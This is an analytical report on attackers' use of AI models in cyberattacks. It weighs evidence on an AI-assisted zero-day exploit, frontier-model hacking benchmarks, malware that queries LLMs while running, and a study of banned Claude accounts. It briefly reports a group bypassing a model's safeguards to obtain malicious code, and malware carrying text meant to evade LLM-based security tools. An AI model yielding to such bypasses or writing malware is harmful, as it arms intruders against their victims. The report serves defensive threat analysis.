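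Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that AI helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because of the exploit's code, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The script had tutorial-style notes, detailed help menus, a textbook layout and the invented severity score mentioned earlier. Security databases assign such scores to published flaws, and nobody had published this one, so there was no official score to copy. A criminal writing for accomplices would have little reason to add a score, but a model may well add one because public write-ups usually include them.

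Google also pointed to the type of flaw, a logic error in which the developer had built a mistaken assumption about trust into the program. The error caused no crash or mishandled data for conventional scanning tools to detect. Google says the leading LLMs are increasingly good at identifying where a program's rules contradict what its developer intended.

The script's features are strong evidence that a model wrote, or at least rewrote, the code. Careful programmers also write long notes and tidy help menus, but the invented score is hard to explain any other way.

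The evidence that a model found the flaw is weaker. The script could look the same if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. The type of flaw is consistent with a model having found it, but people were finding logic errors long before LLMs existed. Google may have unpublished evidence. Based on the published evidence, AI very likely helped write the exploit and may also have helped find the flaw.

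Some news coverage was more definite than Google. SiliconANGLE (2026) called it the first confirmed case of its kind, and The Next Web wrote that the model had found the error and that Google had prevented the attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that Google believes AI was involved and that the company's discovery of the plan "may have prevented" the attack.

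The case is also limited evidence of uplift. The Next Web quotes Google as saying that the group already had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", so a model had not turned beginners into capable attackers. SiliconANGLE reports that the group's mistakes in implementing the exploit probably interfered with its use. The group had completed the third task, possibly with a model's help, but had not clearly managed the fourth.

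There is less evidence about other attempts to find unknown flaws, and Google doesn't report a new flaw from any of them. A group that Google calls UNC2814 used Gemini to help research flaws in router software and a file transfer system. Other actors experimented with giving a model a library of more than 85,000 past cases. Google also saw actors try out agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, which suggests they wanted more reliable exploits before attacking anyone.

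### How much of the rise in zero-days is due to AI?

Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Charrier and colleagues put the 2025 total at 90, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that Google had seen over the previous four years.

AI could have caused some of this increase, but the count can't show how much. Google counts a zero-day when it learns that attackers exploited a flaw before a patch was public. How they found the flaw is often unknown. The count might not even include the exploit from May, because Google may have stopped the criminals before they used it.

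Several other things can raise the number. Attackers often combine flaws, and each one counts separately, so the PaperCut attacks may account for two of August's 22. Investigators keep discovering older incidents, which changes past totals. The commercial market is also growing. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups. If those vendors gained customers, the count could rise even if attackers didn't use AI.

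Chance alone is unlikely to explain August's count. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, fewer than one month in a hundred would have 22 or more. But they don't turn up independently, and a few long chains of flaws or one unusually busy group could produce such a month.

In its analysis of the data up to August, Google put more weight on known flaws. It attributed the year's increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as quoted in Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026). Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives figures from the same analysis that allow a rough check. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about seven a month. Zero-days rose by about three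 a month over the same period. If Google counted both in the same way, flaws that were already public account for the other four, or a little over half of the increase.

AI's role is better documented in attacks on known flaws than in zero-days, because the PaperCut case shows models producing exploits within a day. But Google wrote only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to use AI on patches and announcements than to discover new zero-days. AI probably explains some of the growth in attacks on known flaws. For zero-days, the evidence is one exploit that a model very likely helped to write, which is far too little to support a percentage.

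### What the strongest models can do in tests

Tests show that the best models can do much more than attackers have been seen doing with them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered dangerous enough to justify a project costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Selected organisations used the model to look for flaws in their own code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities.

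The evidence is clearest for exploits. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks test exploitation. In one, the model gets descriptions of 41 real flaws in a browser component and has to exploit them with the standard protections switched on. Another uses 898 flaws with those protections switched off, which makes exploitation easier than in most real attacks.

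Epoch AI found it harder to judge how much better the model was at discovering flaws. No benchmark of that ability was still difficult enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations instead. Their published flaws of high or critical severity exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the project included up to $100 million in credits for using the models, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a more capable model.

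The organisations' own accounts differed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new types of flaw. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. These accounts are compatible because earlier tools had already searched curl thoroughly and left little to find.

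The tests closest to the fourth task use simulated networks, where a model has to link several steps into one attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported significant improvement on these simulations. Models have continued to improve since. Epoch AI's review judged Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier, modestly stronger again.

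Published cases of misuse lag well behind these results, perhaps partly because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public. That restriction may not last. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer think such abilities can be limited to well-meaning users.

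Attackers may also have little need for a new flaw when a stolen password or an old flaw will do, or some may already be using strong models unnoticed. If lack of access to strong models is the main obstacle, misuse should rise soon after comparable models become available for download. If attackers have easier options, misuse could stay low until companies get better at installing patches and protecting passwords.

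### Why more published flaws haven't meant as many more attacks

The number of published flaws rose sharply in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, while another tracker had counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. If finding flaws were the main thing holding attackers back, one might expect a similar increase in attacks.

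VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and in November the figure was still about 1.4%. Other counts also show exploitation growing more slowly than publication:

| Who counted | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
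| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | Year on year, October 2026 | Up 105% | Up 37% |

The first row comes from The Next Web. The second comes from Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, and uses the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's list of exploited flaws.

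A steady percentage of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. If 1.4% holds for all of 2026 so far, it implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025. Fewer than half of those 884 had identifiers from 2025, so the 1.4% isn't strictly the share of new flaws that attackers go on to exploit. Google counts only flaws disclosed in 2026 that it has seen attackers exploit, which gives a much lower share of 0.23%.

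The most recent flaws have also had less time to attract attackers. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025, so many of the flaws published this autumn could still join the list. But about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, a number VulnCheck describes as steady. This is some evidence that the surge in publication hasn't yet produced a matching surge in quick attacks.

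VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI tools and saw evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web. The finding suggests that attackers don't particularly favour flaws found with AI. It provides almost no evidence about attackers' own use of AI, because researchers found and reported most of these flaws, and a criminal who finds a zero-day with a model doesn't register it in a public database.

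### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders use the same abilities, and so far there is much more public evidence of their success than of attackers'. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system in which more than 100 specialised agents look for flaws, debate whether they are real and try to prove that they are. The system found all 21 flaws that testers had planted in private software, with no false alarms. It also found 96% of the flaws confirmed over five years in one Windows component and 100% in another. The planted flaws are the more convincing test, since training data may have included descriptions of the older ones.

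False alarms matter because a person has to check each report. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. The model's skill with exploits looks like its most dangerous ability in an attacker's hands, but it also saves defenders a lot of work, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

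Software makers have the source code of their own products, which outsiders often lack, but theft can remove that advantage. Charrier and colleagues describe spies linked to China who stole technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, and could use it to look for new zero-days.

The number of flaws in existing code is also limited. According to Hinton, Cisco Talos expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has searched that code. If defenders find most of the flaws first, attackers will have fewer left to discover. Although attackers need only one exploitable flaw, defenders can search their own software before releasing it.

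Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it, and attackers can learn where to look from the published fix. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, and the flaw became public in February 2026. Markovic reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more groups within a week. Although a defender's agent had found the flaw, customers who hadn't yet updated were exposed to attackers who may never have found it themselves.

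Companies also have far more fixes to install. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, up from a monthly average of about 100 before June. Talos reported that attackers had exploited only one of them by the time of the release. Administrators can't know which of the others attackers will exploit next, and BeyondTrust's customers had at most four days to install the fix they needed.

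## Malware development and payload crafting

Attackers who have found a way into a network usually need to run software there. The victim's administration tools are sometimes enough, but many attackers bring malware. Four categories on Microsoft's 2024 list each describe a different aspect of such malware.

| Category | What it describes | In the attack on the furniture manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- |
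| Development | The work of building a program | Writing the program that locks the records |
| Payload crafting | The part that runs on the victim's system | Fitting that program to the company's server |
| Anomaly detection evasion | A purpose the code can serve | Making the program's activity look like office work |
| Resource development | Preparation for the attack | Building the tools and planning how to use them |

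### How far the four categories overlap

Some published cases clearly fit one of Microsoft's definitions, but most fit several. Microsoft and Google Threat Intelligence Group described the cases below, though neither classified them this way.

| Case | Development | Payload crafting | Evasion | Resource development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tool that APT27 (China) was building to manage a network of relay devices | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
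| COINBAIT, a kit for fake cryptocurrency exchange pages | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| OtterCookie, malware used by Coral Sleet (North Korea) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crimson Sandstorm's questions about disabling antivirus software | No | No | Doubtful | No |

The category "resource development" covers everything the attackers built, and differs from "development" only by including operational planning. "Payload crafting" is a more useful category because it excludes code that never runs on a victim's system, such as APT27's tool. COINBAIT is a borderline case because its pages run in the victim's browser but install nothing.

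The evasion category is hard to apply. Microsoft's definition is about blending in, but disabling antivirus software does the opposite, and MITRE now lists the two under separate tactics. Microsoft also classified Salmon Typhoon's interest in concealment tactics under operational commands, although that interest fits the definition of evasion better than Crimson Sandstorm's questions do.

Analysts seldom separate the four, partly because they lack the evidence. Crimson Sandstorm's request for help with .NET, for example, could have been for malware or for ordinary software. An analyst who has only the finished malware can usually recognise the payload but can't reconstruct the order in which someone planned, wrote and disguised it. The distinction also rarely changes what defenders do, since the provider will ban the account and the security company will block the file either way.

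An attacker can use a model to write malware that then runs without it, or build malware that contacts a model from the victim's machine. The difference affects what the model's provider can do to stop the malware. If the provider bans the attacker's account in the first case, copies already in use will keep working. In the second case, the malware needs a connection and working access to the model, so the provider may be able to disable part of the malware by cutting off that access.

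### Coral Sleet and the people in charge

According to Microsoft's March 2026 post, Coral Sleet used AI coding tools to generate, refine and rebuild parts of its malware, and got some of the malicious code by bypassing a model's safeguards. Microsoft associates the group with the same North Korean remote-worker activity as Jasper Sleet. Coral Sleet also used agents to create websites for fake companies, set up remote servers, and quickly test and deploy payloads.

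Microsoft calls this workflow "fully AI-enabled", but says in the same post that, in general, people still direct malware development from start to finish. They set the objectives and decide what to deploy, while the model fixes errors, adapts code to new systems and rewrites functions in other languages. The two statements are compatible if "fully" means that AI took part in every step, including steps a person directed.

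Microsoft also says that AI-assisted development drove rapid growth in Coral Sleet's capabilities. It doesn't count the group's malware versions or compare the growth with the group's earlier pace, so readers can't tell how much of the growth came from the model rather than from practice or new members.

The judgement about human direction was reasonable in March but no longer holds for every group. According to Otto, the system behind the fully automated attack that Google reported in November drafted its own exploits.

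### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Google Threat Intelligence Group has named several malware families that contact a language model, and it describes them in its November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 reports.

| Family | What it used a model for | Experimental or deployed | What limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid antivirus software | Experimental | Unfinished, and unable to compromise a device or network |
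| HONESTCUE | Writing the part that fetches and starts further malware | Probably a proof of concept | Needed access to Gemini, and its developers seemed to have modest skills |
| PROMPTSPY | Interpreting an Android phone's screen and choosing what to tap | Google names no victims | Needed access to Gemini, and Google blocks known versions |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Producing commands to collect documents and system information | Deployed against Ukraine | Ran the model's answers without checking them |
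| QUIETVAULT | Searching for more passwords and keys | Deployed | Needed AI tools already installed on the victim's computer for this search |

PROMPTFLUX is malware designed to use Gemini to rewrite its own code, and it attracted attention because malware that keeps changing sounds hard to stop. Google found one version designed to rewrite itself every hour. In the version Google describes in most detail, however, the developer had switched off the self-rewriting feature, and the program restricted its own use of Gemini. Malware that alters its own code is much older than language models, so only the use of a model was new. Each rewrite could also break the program, since nobody would check the new version before it ran.

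Google did not link HONESTCUE to any known group. It suspected that one person or a small team was testing an idea, because the samples differed only slightly and a single user had uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The requests to Gemini would probably have looked harmless to anyone who didn't know that malware was sending them, so HONESTCUE raises the same dual-use problem as routine scripting.

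PROMPTSPY gave the model the most freedom. The security company ESET found it first, and early reports said it used Gemini to keep itself running on the phone. Google then found that the malware's developers had also designed it to accept other goals. Android malware of this kind usually depends heavily on a human operator, so a version that could navigate a phone by itself would save attackers work. Google doesn't say how reliably PROMPTSPY could do this.

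PROMPTSTEAL is the strongest evidence that this kind of malware has been used in real attacks. In June 2025, Google identified APT28 (Forest Blizzard) using it, and said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. A competent programmer could have written the commands PROMPTSTEAL requested into the malware beforehand, so the model probably added little to what the malware could do. Leaving the commands out of the file may, however, have made its purpose less obvious.

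In a November 2025 report, Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" and listed five pieces of malware with new AI features. Only two of them, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, had appeared in real attacks and used a model while running. FRUITSHELL contains text meant to get past security systems that use language models, but it doesn't call one itself. PROMPTFLUX was still experimental. PromptLock was proof-of-concept ransomware developed by NYU researchers, and NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* says that ESET initially mistook it for an active threat.

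Four months later, Microsoft called such efforts "experimental and uneven" and said that unreliable answers, delays and operational risk were holding them back. That description fits Google's list better than Google's own headline does. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises an analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, of two malware samples that call a model. One sample steals information and has a model feature that didn't work, which the summary calls "AI theater". The other used a model to judge whether the victim's system was safe to infect before releasing its payload.

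### Signs that a model wrote the code

In malware that doesn't call a model, analysts look for signs of AI authorship such as these.

| Sign | Where analysts reported it | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emojis that mark success or failure | OtterCookie | A programmer who likes emojis |
| Conversational notes in the code | OtterCookie, CANFAIL | Notes to a colleague, or copied code |
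| Long names that restate the obvious | Microsoft's general list | A beginner, or a strict style guide |
| Needless layers or backup methods | Microsoft's list, a script found by Huntress | A cautious or inexperienced programmer |
| Several names for the same thing | Microsoft's list | Several human authors |
| Links to a particular AI product | COINBAIT | Little else |

Most of these signs are weak evidence on their own. Microsoft's signs include both overly elaborate code and inconsistent code, and much human code is one or the other. Microsoft doesn't say how often each sign appears in malware that people wrote without AI, so an analyst can't tell whether a green tick in the code makes AI authorship slightly more likely or nearly certain.

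The best signs that a model wrote malware are features a person would have had little reason to write. Comments in CANFAIL's code pointed out which blocks did nothing, even though the attackers had probably added those blocks to make the malware look harmless. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that the attackers had asked a model for filler and left its explanations in. LONGSTREAM, which was also used against Ukrainian organisations, checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. The repetition shows that the code was padding, but a person or a simple program could also have produced it.

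COINBAIT's creators left more direct evidence of AI use. Their fake pages used software components from Lovable, an AI service for building apps, and loaded images from its servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group also noticed detailed progress messages in the code and a more complex structure than such pages need. The link to Lovable is much more convincing than the messages, because human developers write such messages too.

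SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that Huntress recovered from a break-in on 3 June 2026. The script's title included the phrases "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which read like a model's reply to a user who had complained that earlier versions didn't work. The script still contained a placeholder instead of a server name. It also had several backup methods for the same job and an unusually colourful display.

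The script listed the users and computers on the victim's network and turned the results into spreadsheets and a report. An administrator might run a similar script to take inventory, but the intruder used this one to map someone else's network.

Analysts can conclude even less from a lack of signs. Compiling a program into instructions that a computer can run directly removes the comments and often many of the names. The clearest cases are therefore likely to be scripts and web pages, where the original text survives. Any count based on style will miss most compiled malware. An attacker may also tidy up a model's code or copy code that someone else produced with AI.

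Even when analysts correctly identify AI-written code, they learn little about uplift, because the model may only have added comments to a program that a person had already finished. Many legitimate developers now use the same tools, so AI-written code is also weak evidence that a program is malware.

### Rewriting and repair

Models help most with work that programmers already know how to do but find slow. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC795, a Chinese group, use Gemini several days a week to troubleshoot code and do research. Another Chinese group, probably APT41, used it to translate code between programming languages and to explain publicly available tools. The Iranian group APT42 used it to debug and generate code for new malware. None of these uses required the model to invent a new kind of attack.

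Rewriting malware may matter more than its modest description suggests, because antivirus software has traditionally recognised malware by its signature, a pattern taken from a known sample. A new version that does the same job with different code can avoid detection. With a language model, a group that once needed a week to rebuild a tool in another programming language might now do it in an afternoon. SC Media notes that the script Huntress recovered was a one-off and therefore matched no existing signature.

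The benefit is smaller against software that watches what a program does. Ransomware still has to lock files, whichever programming language its author used. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that existing tools caught AI-enabled malware in the same ways as conventional malware, and AI changed how people wrote the code rather than how it behaved. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells such tools, but the reasoning is sound as long as the malware does the same things after the rewrite.

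A change in the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, also called MuddyWater, is better evidence of a new capability. The group had relied on public tools but began developing its own malware, using Gemini to help with the research. Google Threat Intelligence Group called this an evolution in the group's abilities. A model that explains unfamiliar code would plausibly make such a move easier, though TEMP.Zagros may also have hired better programmers.

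The same group's experience also shows how risky this help can be. The group asked Gemini about a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. A human programmer could have leaked those details too, but the group gave them directly to Google, which was looking for the group and used the information to disrupt the wider campaign.

### Can unskilled people now produce working malware?

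Whether beginners can produce working malware depends on what "working" means. A program may run on its author's computer but fail on a victim's, or security software may stop it before it does any damage. Most of the evidence that beginners can succeed is about writing the program.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported that a user with limited technical skills had used Claude to progress from a simple script generator to a graphical program for producing malware meant to avoid detection. Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone deployed the malware. In August, it reported that a criminal had sold ransomware packages on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the seller could not have built or fixed essential parts, such as the encryption, without Claude.

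The August case is the stronger of the two because the seller had a product to offer to other criminals. But an experienced programmer may ask basic questions about an unfamiliar subject, so requests for help are an imperfect measure of skill. Advertising ransomware also doesn't show that any buyer used it successfully.

Criminals also advertise AI services that promise malware to people who can't write it. One of these, Xanthorox, claimed to have its own custom model, but Google found that it relied on commercial products, including Gemini. Customers may still have received usable code. The case suggests that such sellers depend on mainstream models, and Google was able to disable the accounts behind the service.

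*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports Google's finding that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and expand their attacks. The headline is about attackers' resources rather than their skill, and a model that saves a good programmer time doesn't make a beginner competent.

Unit 42 provides the main evidence against the claim. It collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, searched for them on its customers' computers, and found 12, or 3%. Many of the others were demonstrations, files that companies used to test their defences, or conventional malware with an AI product's name attached. Unit 42 concluded that creating malware is a different problem from deploying it successfully, and that malware authors had not yet used AI to solve the problem of deployment.

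Even the 12 include weak examples. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think was partly written with a language model. The most widespread sample posed as a recipe app and reached more than 50 organisations, but Unit 42 doesn't describe a model as having any role in its operation. Another was included because it arrived alongside AI-themed lures. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running.

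FunkSec's developers produced the seven versions between 1 and 6 January 2025, a pace that Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI help. This is weak evidence, since a programmer can make a small change and compile a new version several times a day. The other researchers' assessments are stronger evidence that a model was involved.

Unit 42's low figure also has limits. Unit 42 searched for exact copies of known files, so it would have missed a version with even one changed character, and AI makes changed versions easier to produce. The sample could include only malware that somebody had already connected with AI. Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its customer data end in June 2025, before Google found HONESTCUE and before the much more capable coding models of 2026. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a beginner could do with those models.

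Some people with little training can get a model to write malware that runs, and this has probably become easier since Anthropic's 2025 cases. There is much less evidence that they can get that malware past a well-defended company's security.

Attackers may not need to develop malware. The intruder in the Huntress case, whose script apparently took several attempts to fix, logged in with stolen credentials and removed data with legitimate cloud tools.

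## How often each stage appears

Malware development is also the most common specific use in the largest published count of how attackers use a language model. Two-thirds of the 832 banned Claude accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude to write malware. Most other reports describe a few cases that a company picked because they were notable, so this June 2026 study is the best available source on how common each stage is. But it covers only one company's bans, and several of its main figures are easy to misread.

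### How Anthropic chose and classified the accounts

Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study leaves out bans with too little detail to classify.

The study's 13,873 observations cover 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in version 18 of the MITRE framework. About 99% of the observations fall in the part of the framework for business networks, and the rest concern mobile devices.

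| What the account used Claude for | Level in the MITRE framework | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any form of defence evasion | Tactic | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities of any kind | Technique | 69.0% |
| Developing malware | Sub-technique | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | Technique | 64.7% |
| Taking data from a local system | Technique | 55.9% |
| Impairing defences | Technique | 54.9% |
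| Hiding code inside a legitimate process | Technique | 30.3% |
| Any form of lateral movement | Tactic | 6.5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because a tactic includes many techniques. MITRE listed 64 techniques for defence evasion, including those for mobile devices, and the banned accounts used 32 of them. An account needed to use only one to count towards the 84.4%. Disguising files and impairing defences both belonged to this tactic, so at least 35% of all accounts must have sought help with both.

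Guru and colleagues call each account an "actor", but a group may have several accounts. For example, the Korean-language ChatGPT accounts described earlier were each used for one kind of task. A count like this one would include the people behind them several times, and each "actor" would appear to do a narrower range of work than the whole operation did.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. The counts support this less directly than they seem to, because a technique describes what code does, not when the attacker asked for it. The US telecommunications company Verizon used an earlier version of the same data in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. According to the report, the data include both accounts that had Claude write code for a technique and accounts that had Claude carry it out.

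Someone who writes a program at home to copy files from other people's computers therefore gets the same label as someone copying files inside a victim's network. More than half of the accounts have that label, but this doesn't mean that more than half had broken into anything. The low figure for lateral movement is more informative. Even with code-writing included, only 54 accounts had used Claude for it, so at most 54 had used it to move through a real victim's network.

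### Why lateral movement is both 6.5% and 0.7%

Guru and colleagues found lateral movement in 6.5% of accounts and 0.7% of observations. The first figure measures how many attackers used Claude for lateral movement at all, and the second how much of the recorded behaviour was lateral movement.

Lateral movement accounted for about 97 of the 13,873 observations, or fewer than two for each of the 54 accounts that did it. The average account in the study had nearly 17 observations in total. Lateral movement was therefore rare among the accounts and made up only a small part of the recorded behaviour of those that did it.

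The gap is probably even wider for malware development. Accounts averaged nearly 17 observations each, close to the median of 16 different techniques, which suggests that Guru and colleagues usually recorded a technique once per account, however often the account used it. If so, the 560 accounts that developed malware contributed about 560 observations of it, or 4% of the total. An accurate summary of the study could then say either that malware development appeared in 67% of accounts or that it made up 4% of observations.

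Neither figure measures the amount of work. If an observation is one technique recorded once for one account, a month spent on a piece of malware counts the same as a single request for help with it. One account can also add many observations to a tactic that has many techniques, which raises the count for defence evasion relative to lateral movement.

Impact, exfiltration, privilege escalation and lateral movement together made up 8.7% of observations. These include the stages in which attackers steal or destroy things, but many attackers never reach some of them, with or without a model. Someone who sells password-stealing malware, for example, has no need to move through a company's network. Judging whether 8.7% is low would require a comparison with similar attacks by people who don't use AI. The study doesn't make that comparison, though Guru and colleagues note that some staples of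 real attacks, such as manipulating cloud infrastructure, are notably less common in their data.

### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components:

- Threat (0 to 35 points) covers how clear the account holder's bad intentions were, their technical skill, any links to known threats, and their efforts to avoid detection.
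- Vulnerability (0 to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm and how the person reached it. Here the word doesn't mean a software flaw.
- Impact (0 to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences of the model's involvement.

Many risk formulas multiply such components because an attack needs all of them to succeed. If one is zero, as when a capable attacker has nothing to attack, the immediate risk is zero too. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases defenders should look at first, and a zero can hide an important one. In their example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. The beginner means no harm, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had helped make it.

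The three accounts below use invented numbers to compare the methods. The last column converts each component to a fraction of its maximum, multiplies the fractions and scales the result to 100.

| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builds working malware, with no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Moderate on everything | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |
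| Beginner who does real damage | 7 | 28 | 21 | 56 | 11.2 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the malware builder last, although Anthropic would have good reason to investigate that account before anyone used the malware. Adding them ranks it ahead of the moderate account, but also gives the malware builder and the beginner the same total, 56, for very different reasons. A reader who sees only that total can't tell whether anybody was harmed.

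A true zero may be rare because the Impact component includes potential consequences. An investigator would probably give working malware some points even if it had no victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

### Who scored highest

The average score was 46.8, while the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted a high score nearly as well. Stealing stored passwords and controlling computers remotely were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than in the whole group.

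Attacks that involve lateral movement score higher partly because of how the score works. An attacker moving through a victim's network has usually shown clear intent and is close to doing damage, and both add points. Moving through a network also tends to take more expertise, which adds points for skill. Lateral movement is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but the higher scores don't show that Claude contributed more to those attacks than to others.

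Technical skill weakly predicted the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total, so that they weren't comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and what remained. Skill therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

The number of techniques an account used was an equally weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and got the maximum score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more techniques.

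Anthropic infers that AI can now do highly technical work for people who lack the skill themselves. That is plausible, but there are at least two other reasons to expect a weak correlation. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so it could underrate an expert who asks short, lazy questions or overrate a beginner who pastes in an expert's code. Such errors would make any relationship look weaker. The study also includes only people whose activity was serious enough for a ban and detailed enough to classify. If that removed most of the least capable users, the remaining accounts would differ less in skill, which usually lowers a correlation.

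Chat-only accounts scored about as high as the others, even though the score gives the most points for access through an API or a coding agent, because both can automate actions. Chat-only accounts may have scored higher on something else, the extra points may be too few to matter, or there may have been too few of these accounts to reveal a difference.

### Why more accounts scored medium or higher

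The share of accounts with a medium, high or critical score rose from about 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. This rise is much too large to be chance if the two halves had similar numbers of accounts.

Almost all of the change was from low to medium. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version of the data, which ends a month earlier, scored high or critical. That is at most seven accounts. Over the whole year, a little under half of all accounts scored medium or higher, so the boundary between low and medium seems to be near the middle of the scores. A modest rise in the typical score could therefore have moved many accounts from low to medium.

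Guru and colleagues think that attackers' behaviour explains at least part of the rise. In the second half they saw more people with low or medium skill using Claude during live operations as well as to prepare for them. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators learned to spot work inside a compromised network, they would have banned more people for it even if the same number were doing it.

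Changes in the models could also have raised the scores. One component measures how far the model could enable the harm, so the same request might score higher with a newer, more capable Claude. That would still be an increase in risk, but it wouldn't mean that attackers had become more ambitious. A move towards coding agents would raise scores in a similar way, but chat-only accounts had similar totals, which suggests that this effect was small.

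### Did attackers move from phishing to work inside networks?

Guru and colleagues report four changes between the first and second half-years as signs of a "subtle directional shift" towards later stages.

| Technique | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Account Discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a system) | Up 8.9% |
| Automated Exfiltration (copying data out automatically) | Up 6.2% |
| Phishing | Down 8.6% |
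| Develop Capabilities | Down 12% |

They don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. The figures can hardly be percentage points of all observations, because all exfiltration techniques together made up 2.8% of observations over the year. If each half of the year had about the same number of observations, a single technique that rose from zero to 6.2% would already average 3.1%.

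That leaves relative changes and percentage points of accounts. Relative changes seem more likely, because Guru and colleagues describe an increase in "occurrences" and call the shift subtle. They also write "percentage points" explicitly when they report the risk scores that way.

Whether 8.9 is a relative percentage or a number of percentage points strongly affects how easily chance could explain the rise. As an invented example, if each half-year had 400 accounts and 80 of them (20%) used Claude for account discovery in the first half, a relative rise of 8.9% would bring that number to about 87, while a rise of 8.9 percentage points would bring it to about 116. Chance could easily produce seven extra accounts but would seldom produce 36. If the published figures instead compare raw counts, a change in the number of accounts that Anthropic banned could explain some of the difference between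 the half-years.

The four changes point in the same direction, since account discovery and exfiltration come later in an attack than phishing and building tools. But with 482 techniques to choose from, a few would move in any given direction by chance. Guru and colleagues also found that the overall pattern, with little use in the later stages, was stable throughout the year.

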